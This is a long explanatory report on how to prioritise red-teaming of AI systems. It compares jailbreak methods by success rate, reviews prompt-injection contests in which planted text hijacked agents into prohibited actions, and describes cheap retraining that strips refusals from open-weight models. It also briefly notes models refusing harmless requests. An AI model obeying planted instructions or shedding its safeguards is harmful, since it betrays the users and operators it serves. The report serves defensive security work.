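|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, such as encodings and stock role-plays | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR, which keeps refining a prompt | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial test) | not tested |
| Tree search, which explores several rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

*Attack success rates from Franco.*

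Static disguises almost never worked. Franco tried six on every request, nearly 47,000 attempts per model, and only 17 succeeded against Fable 5. Static disguises therefore worked on at most 0.2% of requests, compared with 5% for tree search. Anyone who tested Fable 5 only with these disguises would have greatly underestimated how often it could produce harmful answers.

More elaborate attacks weren't always necessary, though. A single persuasive rewording worked almost as often as tree search on Fable 5.1, and about half of the search's successes against each Fable model came at its first step. The static disguises mainly lacked wording suited to the particular request, which another model can supply cheaply.

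Fable 5 is also one of the models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for one technique that would work on most requests about weapons or cyberattacks, while Franco counted any harmful answer across ten broad categories. Franco's combination of persuasion and tree search never got Fable 5 to help develop a software exploit, but it succeeded on about 22% of attempts involving misinformation. A good result for one kind of harm is therefore weak evidence about another.

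A good result on one version may not hold for the next, either. The success rate for persuasion rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model in the later round, which may account for some of the increase. Franco is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size.

Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. The study supports this if "reliably breakable" means that someone trying thousands of harmful requests will get some harmful answers. It doesn't show that an attacker with one particular request will usually succeed, since tree search failed on more than 90% of requests to every model. The study also left out output filters and account monitoring, and nobody has checked a large sample of the answers by hand.

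### When one attacker is enough

For many harms, stopping nearly all attackers is almost as good as stopping all of them. A safeguard that defeats 999 out of 1,000 fraudsters prevents most of the fraud. But if the 1,000 people want to build a biological weapon, the one who gets through might kill thousands, so what the most capable attacker can do matters more than the most common attacks.

Nasr and colleagues' competition shows how a group can succeed even when most attempts fail. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to plant instructions that would divert AI agents. In the challenge involving MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any protected model, but the competitors still beat every challenge in the study.

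At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favored people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A red team that hires one expert could easily miss an attack that a different expert would find.

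One reply is that someone with unlimited time and money can eventually defeat almost any system. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of resources to find out whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. This makes sense when a defence's developers have said it is robust. But if nearly every system can be broken, knowing that a particular one can be doesn't help a team decide what to fix first. Ehghaghi and colleagues agree with Microsoft's red team that the aim should be to make attacks too costly for realistic attackers.

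Testers can deal with this by assuming a strong attacker with definite limits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or deliberately weakened safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. If testers with these advantages need 200 hours to succeed, an outsider of similar skill will probably need longer. The paper acknowledges that researchers still don't know how to turn this sort of difficulty into an estimate of overall risk.

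The argument about catastrophic harm also applies only where a jailbreak could contribute to a catastrophe. A shop's chatbot, for example, doesn't need to withstand an attack by a government laboratory.

### Costly to find, cheap to copy

An attack may be costly only for the first person to use it. The best evidence comes from ordinary software. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before the public knew about them. After the flaws became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

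Jailbreaks can be even easier to copy, since some are only a paragraph of text. If a group spends $10,000 finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, it costs $10 per user. A red team that dismissed the jailbreak as too expensive for ordinary criminals would no longer be right once somebody published it.

Developers who wait for publication before testing may have very little time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* describes another study in which the average time to exploit was five days among flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers went on to use.

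But most flaws are never widely exploited. The same paper cites a study of 75,807 known flaws, only about 4% of which had public exploit code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) adds that attackers never use many of the flaws that do have such code. The 18 flaws were unusual because someone had already found them worth exploiting in secret. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that thousands of people will soon copy every costly attack.

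Once the developer of a hosted model learns of a published jailbreak, it may be able to block it for all users at once, whereas a software company often has to wait for its customers to install an update. A developer that has released its model's weights is worse off than either, because it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Automation and who attacks

Automation can make an attack cheaper even if nobody publishes it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of what an attack is worth to a criminal who wants money:

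value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose an obscure program has 1,000 users, and a criminal could make $5 from each. An exploit that costs $20,000 to develop would lose the criminal $15,000. If AI reduces the development cost to $2,000, the same exploit would make a $3,000 profit. The program was safe only because attacking it was unprofitable, so it could become unsafe even if its code stays the same.

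Carlini and colleagues think this will mostly affect the choice criminals have usually had to make between generic attacks on millions of people and careful attacks on a few valuable targets. An AI system could study each victim and tailor attacks on a large scale. In one test on half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a language model found about twice as many passwords as conventional software. But it cost at least $60, compared with $1.50 for the software, so the better attack wouldn't always have been worth the money.

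In May 2025, the paper judged that language models were not yet as good as human experts at finding security flaws. The models have improved enormously since then. lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, using about 1,000 runs costing less than $20,000 in total. At roughly $20 a run, an attacker can afford to fail nearly every time, and lucavauda argues that the main question is now how many attempts they can afford.

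Jailbreaking may also come to require less skill. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), four reasoning models were given general instructions and tried to jailbreak nine other models, with no human help during the conversations. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced the most harmful kind of answer. An attacker using this method wouldn't need much skill.

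The overall rate of 97% overstates how dependable the method was, because it counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings worked. The weakest attacker, Qwen3 235B, succeeded on only 13% of requests, even when success against any of nine targets counted. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the most harmful kind of answer to only two of the 70 requests, whichever model was attacking.

The study also shows that a test that takes very little effort can be misleading. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score of the nine targets, slightly below DeepSeek-V3. Under attack, Claude was by far the most resistant model, while DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 90% of the requests. All the scores for direct requests were low, and the small differences between them did not predict how the models would respond under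 attack.

Automation also weakens the case for testing only simple attacks, because red teams can use the same tools. An adaptive attack that once took an expert all day may now take a model a few minutes. The records of attackers using simple pretexts come partly from a period when more ambitious attacks took much more work, so they may soon be out of date.

### Finding flaws or supporting a claim

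The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different reasons for testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who recommend simple attacks first, were trying to find weaknesses that Microsoft's product teams could fix. Nasr and colleagues were checking whether defences reputed to be robust really were.

Suppose a tester finds one jailbreak after 80 hours of adaptive work. If the aim is to find fixable flaws, this may be a poor use of time, since 80 hours of simple testing might have exposed ten problems that are more common. But if the developer wants to claim that a skilled attacker would need at least 200 hours, that one jailbreak disproves the claim. A weaker claim, such as that most novices would give up, might still be true.

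A team looking for flaws can stop when further testing finds too little to be worthwhile. A team supporting a claim has to test against the strongest attacker the claim covers. It can leave out attackers the claim doesn't mention, but it shouldn't skip a difficult attack just because most people wouldn't try it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows what the second kind of testing might involve. A hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant's expected large-scale harm stays below a chosen threshold. Red-team members try to get around the safeguards, and the developer records how many harmful requests each of them fulfils over time. It then adjusts the results for obstacles it has tested separately, such as account bans. A list of old jailbreaks that no longer work wouldn't show how long an attacker would take to find a new one.

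Static tests can still be useful because they are quick to repeat after each update and make it easy to notice when an old weakness has returned. UK AISI lists them alongside red teaming as evidence developers might gather about their safeguards.

Testing cannot prove that a system is secure. As Nasr and colleagues point out, at best an evaluation can show that the testers failed to break the defence. That failure is stronger evidence of security when the testers tried harder.

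### What a pass shows

Failing a cheap test is usually more informative than passing one, because any attacker can exploit the weakness it reveals. A pass shows only that those attacks rarely or never worked on that version, with those safeguards, for those kinds of harm. If the testers chose the attacks at random from a larger collection, they can also estimate how often the other attacks in it would work. A developer can conclude from these results that it has fixed a known weakness, or that an attacker who only copies old jailbreaks will probably fail.

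A cheap test can sometimes predict the results of a costlier one if both use similar techniques. For example, FAR.AI's random combinations and its expert's combinations showed the same models to be weakest, in much the same areas. The prediction is much less reliable when the costly attack works differently, such as when the attacker can hold a conversation or rewrite a prompt after each refusal.

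A pass is especially weak evidence for ranking systems that all score close to zero, as the versions of GPT-5 Mini did on the fixed attack. Comparing them requires an attack strong enough to succeed sometimes.

A developer that has run only cheap tests can reasonably say, for example, that none of 2,000 published jailbreaks worked on this version. It shouldn't say that the system resists jailbreaks, because that claim also covers attackers who can change their approach when the first attempt fails. Before claiming that, the developer should at least have someone who knows the safeguards spend a few days trying to get around them.

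## How does the kind of system being tested change the priorities?

An attack that costs almost nothing against one system can be useless against another. Instructions hidden in a web page can take over an assistant that browses the web, but they don't reach a chatbot that reads only what its user types. Retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests can cost less than $200 if its weights are public, but most users of a closed chatbot can't retrain it at all.

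Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to begin with the harm a system could do, which depends on its abilities and where people use it. The team can then work back to the ways an attacker might cause that harm.

### A hosted chatbot

Users of a hosted chatbot can usually only send it messages and files. The provider can monitor what they send, ban their accounts and change the safeguards at any time. These limits favour attacks that need few attempts and no inside access, such as false claims about who is asking and why.

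*Guardrails Under Test* shows how much a user's stated purpose can affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. In a pilot study, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The models complied with 17% of the requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same thing. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so the figures mainly describe open-weight models, but the test takes so little effort that it is worth running on any chatbot.

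Each kind of input needs its own tests. Microsoft's red team tricked a model with text written on an image, although the model had usually refused similar requests when the testers typed them. That attack takes only basic image-editing software, but it can't be used on a text-only chatbot. A developer that adds images or voice to a chatbot should repeat old attacks in the new format, including ones that the text version resists.

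Some providers also let customers retrain a hosted model. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which retraining a commercial model on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars, was enough to remove its safeguards. If a provider offers this service, its red team should test it early, because a successful attack could make jailbreaks unnecessary.

Other weaknesses lie outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention researchers who used token lengths to work out the contents of encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Safety training would not have prevented this, because the fault was in how the services sent their data.

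### An agent that reads outside material

Besides writing text, an AI agent can take actions such as sending email, buying goods or changing files. Results from large public contests suggest that red teams should test agents for prompt injection early.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office.

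| What the attacker got the agent to do | Attack through the chat | Attack through planted material |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All attacks, including types not shown | 5.7% | 27.1% |

*Success rates per session, from Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment.*

The gap was widest for prohibited actions, which are the main reason an agent can be more dangerous than a chatbot. The two kinds of attack weren't always tested in the same scenarios, so planted instructions may not be nine times as effective. Still, a team that tested an agent only through its chat window would probably miss its most serious weaknesses.

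Gray Swan's next large contest on hijacking agents was harder because attackers also had to hide what they had done from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2025, when the organisers counted sessions instead of attempts and didn't require concealment.

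Attackers in the contest had more information than they normally would, because they saw the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection. But someone who already has a working injection can succeed much more than 0.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had beaten, at least half worked again.

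Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. Only one tactic was among the three most effective for more than one type of agent, so a list of attacks written for an email assistant may be a poor test of a coding agent. Some attacks did work more broadly. With small changes, a template that told the agent it was in a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

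A red team with several models to test can save effort by starting with the most robust one. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks they took from Qwen3 VL 235B, a much less robust model, worked on Opus. However, attacks on the most robust model usually take the longest to find.

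Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than attacking a chatbot. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that some chatbots in the company's first contest, in 2024, were broken within minutes, and even the best usually within about a day. The most successful contestant on the original platform was a lawyer who happened to be good at tricking models. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the platform with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking agents. Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to attack today's systems.

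The extra work of testing agents doesn't make them a lower priority. Much of that work falls on the testers, who have to build a realistic simulation to avoid damaging anything, while a criminal can attack the real product. Someone who copies an attack template like the simulation one may also need far less skill than the person who wrote it.

The software around the model needs testing too. Microsoft's attack combining handwritten injections with a script worked only because the product could call internal functions and run code. The same prompts would have achieved little against a chatbot that could do neither.

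In another operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an AI video service was using an outdated software component. Without having to trick a model, an attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file that made the service contact internal systems outsiders can't normally reach. The developer updated the component and isolated it from the network. Checking for outdated software is a routine part of security testing, so it makes sense to do it before a long search for prompts that trick the model.

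Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input should assume the model can produce any output, including private information it has been given. If so, a red team testing an agent should spend less time proving that someone could hijack it and more time finding out what a hijacker could do next.

### A model whose weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run gradient-based attacks such as GCG on that exact model for as long as they like, with no provider to notice the failed attempts. The usual objection to testing these attacks, that outsiders lack the weights, therefore doesn't apply.

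But an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. With GCG, the attacker has to search for a suffix for each request or find a universal one, whereas the model needs to be retrained only once. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, retraining on a single graphics card has cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%, for less than $200. Retraining is probably cheaper for someone who wants hundreds of answers, though a role-play may still be cheaper for someone who wants only one.

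Most attackers don't have to retrain a model themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like those of an AI developer. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than what any one group can do. Once a professional team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people had already retrained many open-weight models to do harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. Two stripped models in the *Guardrails Under Test* pilot complied with 89% and 100% of its harmful requests.

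Very large models are harder to misuse this way. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. *Guardrails Under Test* counters that size is only a temporary barrier, since someone with enough hardware could run a model with its refusals removed and let anyone with an account use it.

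A red team testing an open-weight model should find out what it can do without its safeguards. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, while keeping its general abilities intact. On one biology test, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, so a team that tested only that version would have thought it very safe. After further training in biology and web browsing, the modified model scored higher than human experts.

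The full test assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Even then, the retrained model was less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model, which helped persuade the company to release it. A smaller developer could start by removing its own model's refusals, which takes much less work, and then measuring what the model can do.

Some developers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that attackers can consistently undo these within dozens of training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods withstand several hundred steps.

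Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better than methods applied later. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a study in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as those methods did. But Tse and colleagues note that such a model can still use dangerous information from a document or a web search, so red teams should test it with access to both.

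Prompts still matter when the attacker isn't the person running the model. A criminal who wants to hijack a company's agent can't retrain the company's copy of the model. But if the weights are public, the criminal can search for an effective injection on a private copy, then plant the text where the agent will read it. This may be one of the best reasons to test gradient-based attacks on a language model, especially if no human will read the planted text. The attack would be less reliable if the company had retrained its copy or added filters.

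### A small model with limited abilities

A small model may resist an attack only because it isn't capable enough for the attack to work. Large models can often read base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but a small model may not be able to. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained". Testing it with advanced encodings wastes effort, and the results could mislead because a failure to understand a request can look like a refusal.

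A tester can check this in a minute by asking the model to decode a harmless sentence. If it can't, the team can skip the harmful versions, at least until the developer releases a more capable model.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge. A small model is likely to have only basic knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, so it may not need specialist testing in those subjects. It may also be harder to jailbreak if it follows instructions poorly. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, they found that the larger ones generally followed instructions better.

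Small models are still vulnerable to attacks they understand. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which an automated attack tool called PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B, a model with only about 4 billion parameters, in 69% of 560 practice tasks. A hijacked agent can do harm without specialist knowledge such as chemistry, for example by sending a confidential file to a stranger.

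The experiment also shows why a large number of successful attacks can be misleading. PISmith found 7,132 working injections, and a second tool, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers retrained two copies of the model, each to resist one tool's injections, then tried new attacks on both copies in 40 tasks. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers think this was partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks.

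The test was small, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. Small models are cheap to attack thousands of times, so their testers should be especially careful to count different techniques instead of successful prompts.

### When attackers can switch models

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever capable model refuses least. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, sent six models 1,849 prompts designed to elicit such help. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report that the leading open-weight model gave harmful, usable answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for fewer than 16%, and the two best of these for fewer than 1%.

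People wrote the prompts using 20 tactics, but each test was a single message, and another model judged the answers. The rates might be higher in longer conversations, and retraining would probably raise the open-weight model's rate much further.

Oathout and colleagues argue that a frontier model protects no one by refusing to explain a basic security tool, because a legitimate developer loses help and an attacker turns to a more permissive model. This is persuasive for tasks that both models can do, but on harder tasks the attacker can lose a lot of ability by switching.

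The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but on average it reached only step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best US models, which the testers ran without their usual external safeguards, reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, those models developed an attack that could run any code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

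The developer of a leading closed model should therefore concentrate its most expensive tests on harmful tasks that freely available models do badly. It will have to revise its list of those tasks often, because the *Singapore Consensus* says open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, and Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

An attacker can also combine models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who has a weaker model without safeguards and a stronger one with them. The attacker could ask the stronger model only for the parts of the job that look harmless and use the weaker one for the rest. Oathout and colleagues score whole conversations partly to catch people who split up harmful tasks, but scoring conversations wouldn't catch someone who spread the parts across several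 accounts.

Open-weight models may also help attackers practise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers could use them to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models without the provider noticing. The similarity matters because the injections that beat the open-weight Qwen model in Gray Swan's contest failed against Claude Opus 4.5.

Someone who wants to hijack a particular agent, for example to steal the emails that a company's assistant can read, gains nothing from access to a more permissive model elsewhere. A red team testing an agent therefore can't dismiss a weakness on the grounds that attackers have easier targets. The company can switch to a more robust model, however, so the red team may be able to recommend one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests using contest results to compare models for this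 purpose.

### Users who mean no harm

Ranking attackers by sophistication leaves out ordinary users who trigger harmful behaviour by accident. Microsoft's red team plays these users too. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it, even if an attacker could have obtained the same content.

In one operation, the testers posed as people in distress, including someone grieving and someone who talked about self-harm, and had various conversations with a chatbot. The replies were difficult to judge, so the team has been developing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand, because a bias may be visible only across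 many images.

A chatbot's bad responses to people in distress can affect more people than attacks do. If 100,000 people in distress use a chatbot and it responds badly to one in 200, 500 people get a bad response without anyone trying to cause it. Testing these conversations should come near the top of the list for a popular chatbot, but it would matter much less for an agent that only sorts invoices.

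Refusing too much also hurts users with harmless requests, and a red team that counted only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Oathout and colleagues write requests on the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

Companies can damage a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on common, harmless datasets made models less safe. A company that retrains an open-weight model on its customer service records should repeat the basic safety tests afterwards, even if the original developer tested the model thoroughly.

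## How are cost, likelihood and harm combined into a priority others can check?

One way to combine them is to estimate how much harm each kind of attack would do in a year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The attacker's cost isn't a separate term because it already affects the number of attempts. More people will try an attack that takes ten minutes than one that takes a month, so a team that also lowered the priority of high-cost attacks would count the cost twice.

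In one invented example, a shop's AI agent can issue refunds, and each successful attack costs the shop $500. In another, a company's agent can make large payments, and each successful attack costs the company $10 million, but its safeguards stop nearly all simple attacks.

| System | Attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Simple | 10,000 | 2% | $100,000 |
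| Shop | Sophisticated | 5 | 40% | $1,000 |
| Company | Simple | 10,000 | 0.01% | $10 million |
| Company | Sophisticated | 5 | 40% | $20 million |

*Invented figures.*

The shop should test simple attacks first. The company should start with sophisticated attacks, which in its case do twice as much harm as simple ones.

The order reverses because the company's safeguards have made simple attacks so much less successful. If those attacks still succeeded 2% of the time, they would cost the company $2 billion a year, 100 times as much as the sophisticated ones. The higher stakes don't cause the reversal, because they multiply both figures equally, but they can affect the order indirectly by attracting more sophisticated attempts.

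### Which inputs are guesses

The number of attempts is usually the weakest input. Threat reports probably undercount sophisticated attackers. The company estimated five sophisticated attempts, but the true number could easily be two or 50. Their expected harm falls to $8 million with two attempts, which puts simple attacks first again, and rises to $200 million with 50.

A red team can measure the chance of success only for its own attacks, and real attackers may have less skill or more patience. Very low success rates are also hard to measure. The company's ranking depends on simple attacks succeeding less than 0.02% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, its red team would need about 15,000 independent attempts, all failing.

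Harm per success is partly a guess too, because it should include only uplift, the harm that would not have happened otherwise. If half the thieves would otherwise have stolen the same money by phishing an employee, the agent's weakness accounts for only half the loss.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about which estimates are least reliable. It splits risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors in one type of attack, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Their estimates for the chance of success varied much less than those for the other three factors. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such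 limit.

The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but the models often predicted much smaller increases in the other factors, and their estimates were more certain. A red team that uses a model to fill in missing numbers could therefore get a falsely precise answer.

Errors in the inputs multiply. Suppose each of the three inputs has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the team's estimate, and the errors are independent. Even though some errors will cancel out, the 90% range for expected harm extends a factor of nearly seven above and below the estimate. For the company's $20 million estimate, that range is about $3 million to $130 million.

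The ranking of attacks can be more reliable than the estimated amounts of harm. In the example, both kinds of attack do the same harm per success, so an error in that figure doesn't affect their order. With the same uncertainty about the other inputs, simple attacks would rank first for the shop more than 99.9% of the time, but sophisticated attacks would rank first for the company only about 70% of the time. The shop can act on its ranking with rough figures, while the company should test both kinds of attack and try to improve its estimates.

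Murray and colleagues use simulation to deal with uncertainty. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range the experts gave and combines the values, which produces a range of possible harms instead of a single figure. The researchers still advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They published them partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. A red team's estimates could be useful to outsiders for the same reason. Someone who thinks the company will face 50 sophisticated attempts instead of five can change that number and see how the result changes.

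An average can also hide a small chance of catastrophe. A guaranteed loss of $10 million a year and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but only the second could destroy the company. A team should therefore report the worst plausible outcome alongside the average.

### Other ways to calculate risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a more detailed version of the calculation. It estimates the harm separately for each route an attacker could take, multiplies it by how exposed that route is under the planned form of release, and adds up the results. A model that only a few trusted partners can use would have less exposure than one open to everyone. The formula counts only the extra volume of attacks that AI makes possible, not attacks that would have happened anyway.

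The paper also sorts attackers into five tiers. The lowest is unskilled people who make many attempts, and the highest is the equivalent of state hacking groups. With these tiers, testers don't have to decide whether an attack like Hephaestus, which used plain language but took a lot of planning, is "simple".

Some definitions of risk leave out the number of attempts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) multiplies an attack's chance of success by its severity, and judges a model's robustness by the attack with the highest result. This puts sophisticated attacks first even for the shop, where they do only about 1% of the harm. The definition suits a team supporting a claim about security, but not one deciding what to test first.

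### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Red teams rarely know enough about a newly discovered jailbreak to put a dollar figure on it. They can rate its severity instead, but a dispute in June 2026 showed that AI developers and governments had no agreed way to rate severity.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, says the ban was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

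People mainly disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Willison (2026) cites the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who confirmed that the "jailbreak" was really a request to fix code. But CNAS wrote in late June that people still disagreed about how severe the weakness was.

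The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

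| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same thing | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

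*Summary of Anthropic's descriptions of the four axes.*

The scores add up to a rating in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell (2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

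Roughly, the first two axes represent harm per success, and the other two represent the number of attempts and their chance of success. The attacker's cost affects the last two axes. A jailbreak that takes months to find scores low on discoverability, and one that needs constant adjustment scores low on ease of weaponisation.

The scorers can raise the final rating above the total but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced a hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another. This rule makes it harder for a developer to play down a weakness in its own model after scoring. But the scores still involve judgement, which matters most for capability gain, because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0.

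Anthropic also has an interest in how the scale treats capability gain. If other models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the jailbreak behind the dispute would score at or near zero. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but someone other than the developer should make the comparison when the result matters this much.

### How a rating falls

Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the gain would be zero because every scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the rating would drop to CJS-0.

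A severity rating therefore needs a date, and a red team should revise its ratings when other tools improve, even if its own model hasn't changed. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a similar point about thresholds for dangerous abilities, since what counts as advanced today may become routine defensive practice. A rating can also rise. A secret jailbreak scores zero for discoverability but gets the full score if someone posts it online.

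A low rating means that blocking this jailbreak would prevent little harm, because attackers have other ways to get the information. Attacks that use the information may still do a lot of harm.

Applying this reasoning to each model separately can leave a shared weakness unfixed. If three developers' models all give the same dangerous help, each developer can point to the other two and conclude that its own model adds nothing. Nobody has a strong reason to fix the weakness, even though fixing all three models would make a real difference. Governments or industry groups could avoid this by also rating the weakness across all the models that share it.

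### Adding and multiplying scores

Scores like these are ordinal, meaning they rank things but don't measure how far apart they are. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so arithmetic on the scores can give misleading results.

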